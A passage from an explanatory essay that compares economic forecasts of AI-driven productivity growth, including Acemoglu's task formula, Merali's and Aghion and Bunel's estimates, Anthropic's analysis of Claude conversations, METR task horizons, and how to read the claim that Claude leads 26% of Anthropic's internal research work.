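| Saves 27% of the time on 4.6% of tasks | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Saves 80% of the time on 4.6% of tasks | 2.1% | 4.3% | 10.5% |
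| Saves 80% of the time on 54% of tasks | 33% | 65% | 124% |

The choice of elasticity hardly changes the forecast with Acemoglu's modest inputs, but changes it by a factor of almost four when savings are large and cover many tasks. Few experiments on AI measure this elasticity. Demirer and colleagues' work on software is a partial exception. An elasticity of 0.25 best fitted their data, which is close to the first column, but it described successive stages of making software and not the whole economy.

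Merali's forecast shows how much can depend on this choice. Merali uses Acemoglu's formula to forecast that AI will raise American productivity by about 20% in ten years. The calculation starts from the 81% rise in pay per minute in Merali's experiment and assumes that better models cut task time by a further 8% a year. After five years, the midpoint of the decade, workers with AI would produce 175% more per minute than workers without it. Merali enters this 175% as the saving, so the forecast is 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57, or 19.9%.

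But nobody can save 175% of a task's cost. A 175% rise in output per minute saves 64% of the time, which would lower the forecast to about 7%. The original figure makes sense only if the elasticity is about two, because the third formula above uses the rise in output per hour (*s* / (1 − *s*)) instead of the time saved, which Acemoglu uses.

Merali also leaves out Acemoglu's 23%, arguing that running AI costs very little compared with professional wages. This argument is reasonable for a chatbot but less so for agents. At the company He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer per month. Including the 23% would lower the forecast from 7% to 1.7%.

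Merali's result is about 28 times as large as Acemoglu's. The omission of the 23% accounts for a factor of 4.3, the change of scale for 2.8, and the larger time saving for 2.4. Most of the gap therefore comes from how Merali did the calculation, not from new evidence about workers.

### The evidence behind other forecasts

Published forecasts of extra labour productivity growth vary widely, from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points a year in a 2024 review by Filippucci, Gal and Schief that Haskel and Corrado cite.

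In 2023, the Goldman Sachs economists Briggs and Kodnani made one of the first forecasts. According to Acemoglu, they expected AI to raise annual American productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points over ten years, and world GDP by 7%. Coupé and Wu report that the forecast's evidence on productivity came from studies of earlier, non-generative AI. The experiments with chatbots therefore neither support the forecast nor count directly against it.

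Aghion and Bunel put different values into Acemoglu's formula. They assume that AI could affect 60% of work, that using it would be profitable for half of that work, and that it saves 40% of labour costs. This gives a productivity gain of 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's estimate. The wider share of tasks raises the estimate by a factor of 6.6, and the larger saving raises it by a factor of 1.5.

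Aghion and Bunel get their 40% by adding the Copilot exercise to Acemoglu's two studies and using a 25% gain for the call centre, which they read from its later months. Acemoglu left the Copilot exercise out of his main forecast because its large gains are less likely to apply broadly. Aghion and Bunel also combine figures measured on different scales, but converting everything to time saved only lowers the 40% to 39%. Their forecast of 0.68 percentage points a year would fall to 0.25 with the pooled saving of 14.5%, or to 0.12 with the pooled saving of 6.9%.

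They also made a second forecast that uses no evidence about AI. If AI affects productivity as the spread of computers did in the United States from the mid-1990s, it would add 0.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth. If its effect is like that of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, it would add 1.3. Results from AI experiments can't change these numbers, but they can affect how plausible the comparisons look.

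Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) adapted Acemoglu's method to individual industries and added estimates of how quickly firms will adopt AI. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* reports their estimate that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in countries with many exposed industries, such as the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 in countries such as Italy and Japan. Much of each range reflects the speed of adoption, which experiments can't measure when they give people the tool.

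A newer forecast by Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, extrapolates from investment in software, data and research rather than from worker experiments, according to the abstract of a talk in MS2Discovery's *Distinguished Visiting Speaker* series. Haskel expects AI to add as much as one percentage point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe.

The table shows roughly how far each forecast would move if the evidence on productivity were half or twice as favourable. The estimates for Briggs and Kodnani and for Filippucci and colleagues are based on the assumption that the forecast changes in proportion.

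| Forecast | Extra growth a year, in points | Evidence on productivity | If halved | If doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | Writing tasks, call centre | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Aghion and Bunel, formula | 0.68 | Writing tasks, call centre, Copilot exercise | 0.34 | 1.37 |
| Aghion and Bunel, history | 0.8 to 1.3 | None from AI | No change | No change |
| Briggs and Kodnani | 1.5 | Earlier, non-generative AI | 0.75 | 3.0 |
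| Filippucci and colleagues, United States and Britain | 0.4 to 1.3 | Existing studies of tasks | 0.2 to 0.65 | 0.8 to 2.6 |
| Merali | 2.0 | Merali's own experiment | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Haskel, United States | Up to 1.0 | None from worker experiments | No change | No change |
| Anthropic, described below | 1.8 | Claude's estimates of time saved | 0.6 | Not possible |

Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's formula concern total factor productivity, while most of the other forecasts concern labour productivity, which is usually somewhat higher. This difference is too small to explain the gaps between the forecasts.

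### Anthropic's estimate from Claude conversations

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) uses records of 100,000 Claude conversations instead of experiments. Anthropic had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI, and how long it took the user with Claude's help. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and that people saved about 80% of the time.

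Anthropic then matched the conversations to a standard list of the tasks in each occupation, and Claude estimated the share of time workers spend on each task. Anthropic assumed no gain on tasks that did not appear in the conversations. It weighted the results by wages, assumed that the whole economy adopts AI within ten years, and calculated an extra 1.8 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year, equal to about 1.1 points of total factor productivity growth. Anthropic presents this as an exploration of what current use implies, not a prediction, because the estimate leaves out future models and uneven adoption.

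Anthropic measures the gain on each task as the natural logarithm of the time it takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, which corresponds to an elasticity of one. An 80% time saving is therefore a gain of ln(5), or 1.61. For the total to reach 1.8 percentage points a year, the affected tasks must make up about 11% of wages. That share is 2.4 times Acemoglu's, and the gain on each task is about six times his. Unlike Aghion and Bunel's estimate, Anthropic's is high mainly because of the evidence on time saved.

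The forecast depends on Claude's estimates of how long tasks take with and without its help, and those estimates have obvious weaknesses. Anthropic tested Claude on 1,000 software tasks with recorded times. On a logarithmic scale, Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the recorded times, compared with 0.67 for the developers' own estimates, though Claude saw only each task's title and description. The test covered only the time tasks take without Claude. Claude also can't see what a user does after the conversation ends. If a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes with Claude and the user then spends another 18 minutes checking and correcting the result, the saving is 60% instead of 80%. If the saving shrank this much on every task, the forecast would fall from 1.8 points a year to about 1.0.

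A time saving of 40%, as in the ChatGPT writing experiment, would lower the forecast to about 0.6 points, and the 14.5% saving from the pooled studies would lower it to 0.2. The assumed saving of 80% can't double, because no saving can exceed 100%. If AI made people twice as fast as the forecast assumes, the saving would be 90% and the forecast would rise to 2.6 points.

Anthropic later repeated the analysis with a million conversations from November 2025 and a million records from businesses that connect Claude to their own software, and this time it tested two adjustments. The first accounts for Claude sometimes failing. Multiplying the time saved on each task by Claude's estimate of how often it succeeded lowered the forecast to 1.2 points for the conversations and 1.0 for the business records. The second accounts for workers not always being able to swap one task for another. For example,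 a teacher who plans lessons faster still has to spend the same hours in the classroom. Assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the tasks within a job lowered the original forecast to between 0.7 and 0.9 points. Both adjustments together gave 0.8 points for the conversations and 0.6 for the business records.

If workers could switch easily to the tasks that AI speeds up, with an elasticity of 1.5, the forecast would rise to between 2.2 and 2.6 points. The lower figures seem more realistic, because most jobs include tasks that people can't drop. But all of these estimates rely on Claude's judgement of its own work, so any error in that judgement affects them all.

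### Forecasts of rapid transformation

Some people expect AI to change the economy much faster than any of these calculations suggest. They base their forecasts on what AI can do on its own and how quickly that is improving, and very little on how much time it saves workers. Many of them also assume that AI will speed up its own development.

One common measure is METR's task horizon, the longest task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at least half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this horizon has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier.

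Small differences in how fast such a trend grows soon produce large differences in the forecast. If the task horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, it reaches about 1,000 hours, or half a working year, after two years. If it doubles every seven months, it reaches about 170 hours. Experiments on workers don't help forecasters choose between these rates. The task horizon also doesn't show how much of the economy's work resembles the test tasks, so these forecasters have to estimate the share of tasks affected.

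Acemoglu's critics object that his paper leaves out the most important effects. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that even a moderate shift towards research that uses a lot of computing could double the rate of productivity growth. Acemoglu considered AI's effect on science but left it out because he thought large-scale advances were unlikely within ten years. His formula can't test that judgement about timing, and the withdrawn MIT paper can no longer serve as evidence that AI speeds up discovery.

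Economists' models don't settle whether automated research would cause explosive growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises several of them. In some, the tasks that are hard to improve hold back growth even when AI produces new ideas. Aghion and Bunel give the example of AI suggesting millions of new materials that someone still has to test in a laboratory. In another of the summarised models, from 2026, growth can still become explosive if automation advances fast enough.

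### What developer speed-ups add to these forecasts

Developer speed-ups matter to these forecasts because programming is part of AI research. METR calls AI's effect on developers an important input to the acceleration of that research, but it is only one input, and even a large change in it may have a modest effect.

Suppose AI researchers spend half their time programming, and AI doesn't speed up anything else. If AI makes programming take 19% longer, as in METR's first trial, the pace of research falls by about 9%. If it cuts programming time by 18%, as among the returning developers in the second trial, the pace rises by about 10%. Even if programming took no time, the pace would only double. Anyone who forecasts a tenfold acceleration must therefore expect AI to choose experiments, run them and interpret the results as well, and expect the laboratories to have enough computing power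 for them.

Anthropic's own reports support a moderate estimate of the speedup from AI. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast. In October, METR's outside assessment estimated that the work was going about twice as fast, with a wide range. These estimates are more relevant to forecasts of rapid transformation than trials with open-source developers, because they concern the people who build the models.

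### How to read the 26%

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track how much AI contributes to building its successors. Its best-known result is that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, messages and documents from July and sorted them into categories, 378 at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leading" is the level just below full autonomy, where AI does most of a task from a general instruction and a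 person supervises. No category reached full autonomy, but AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work.

The 26% is therefore the share of work that Claude leads, not a measure of how much faster work gets done. If the work that Claude leads took no human time and nothing else changed, the same staff could do 35% more (1 divided by 0.74). If supervising Claude took half as long as doing the work by hand, they could do 15% more. If supervision took just as long, they would gain nothing. The company's gain could also be higher than 35%, because AI probably saves time on much of the work where it collaborates.

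The rise from under 1% to 26% also exaggerates how suddenly the work changed. A category counts only when the rating of AI's part in it reaches the "leading" level. If many categories were already just below that level in February, a modest improvement would have moved them all over it by August. An average rating across the whole scale would show a steadier change.

The other concern is that Claude supplied both the evidence and the ratings. A model might misjudge how much help a colleague gave, and the second model could share the error. Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data and have them monitor measures like this one. Until they have checked it, the 26% is good evidence that Claude has taken on much more of the work since February, but weak evidence of the exact share. The figure shouldn't go into a growth formula, because it is neither a time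 saving nor a share of the economy.

### Do past trials overstate or understate future gains?

There are good reasons to think forecasts based on experiments are too high. The tasks often suited AI, participants seldom had to check facts, and workers spend much of the time they save on other things. If Furman's estimate of half a percentage point and the 2.2% of hours that workers report saving are both right, less than a quarter of the saved time has become measured output. If that share stayed the same, Aghion and Bunel's forecast of 0.68 points a year would shrink to about 0.15. Both inputs are shaky, but a forecaster who assumes all the saved time becomes output should explain why.

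There are also good reasons to think such forecasts are too low. The two studies Acemoglu used tested GPT-3.5 and an assistant from 2020 and 2021, and neither tool could carry out a long piece of work alone. METR's second trial lacked many of the people and tasks for which AI was most useful. Jones and Tonetti argue on theoretical grounds that a firm switches a task from people to machines when the two cost the same. The gain comes only after the switch, because machines improve faster than people, historically by at least five percentage points a year. At that rate, the task would cost about 39% less after ten years than if people had kept doing it. An experiment that measures the saving on one day leaves out this later gain.

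Merali's results suggest that experiments on assisted workers may also understate what a firm could gain by letting AI do some analysis and writing tasks with little human involvement. On such tasks, people without AI earned an average grade of 3.5 out of 7, and people with AI earned 4.3 whichever model they had. The best models working alone scored above 6, so people seem to have made those models' work worse. But Merali's tasks came with complete instructions, which real work often lacks.

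Which objection matters more depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Over the next year or two, most firms will probably still be learning to use AI, so it makes sense to discount the experimental results. Over ten years, the tools of 2022 to 2025 are a poor guide to what AI will do, and the share of tasks it can take on matters more than the time it once saved. Acemoglu's estimate of that share, 4.6%, already looks too low, given how many hours workers report saving and how much more of a task agents can now complete. That is a reason to expect more than 0.07 points a year, but it doesn't establish the 1.8 points in Anthropic's calculation, which depends on an 80% time saving that no experiment on ordinary work has confirmed.
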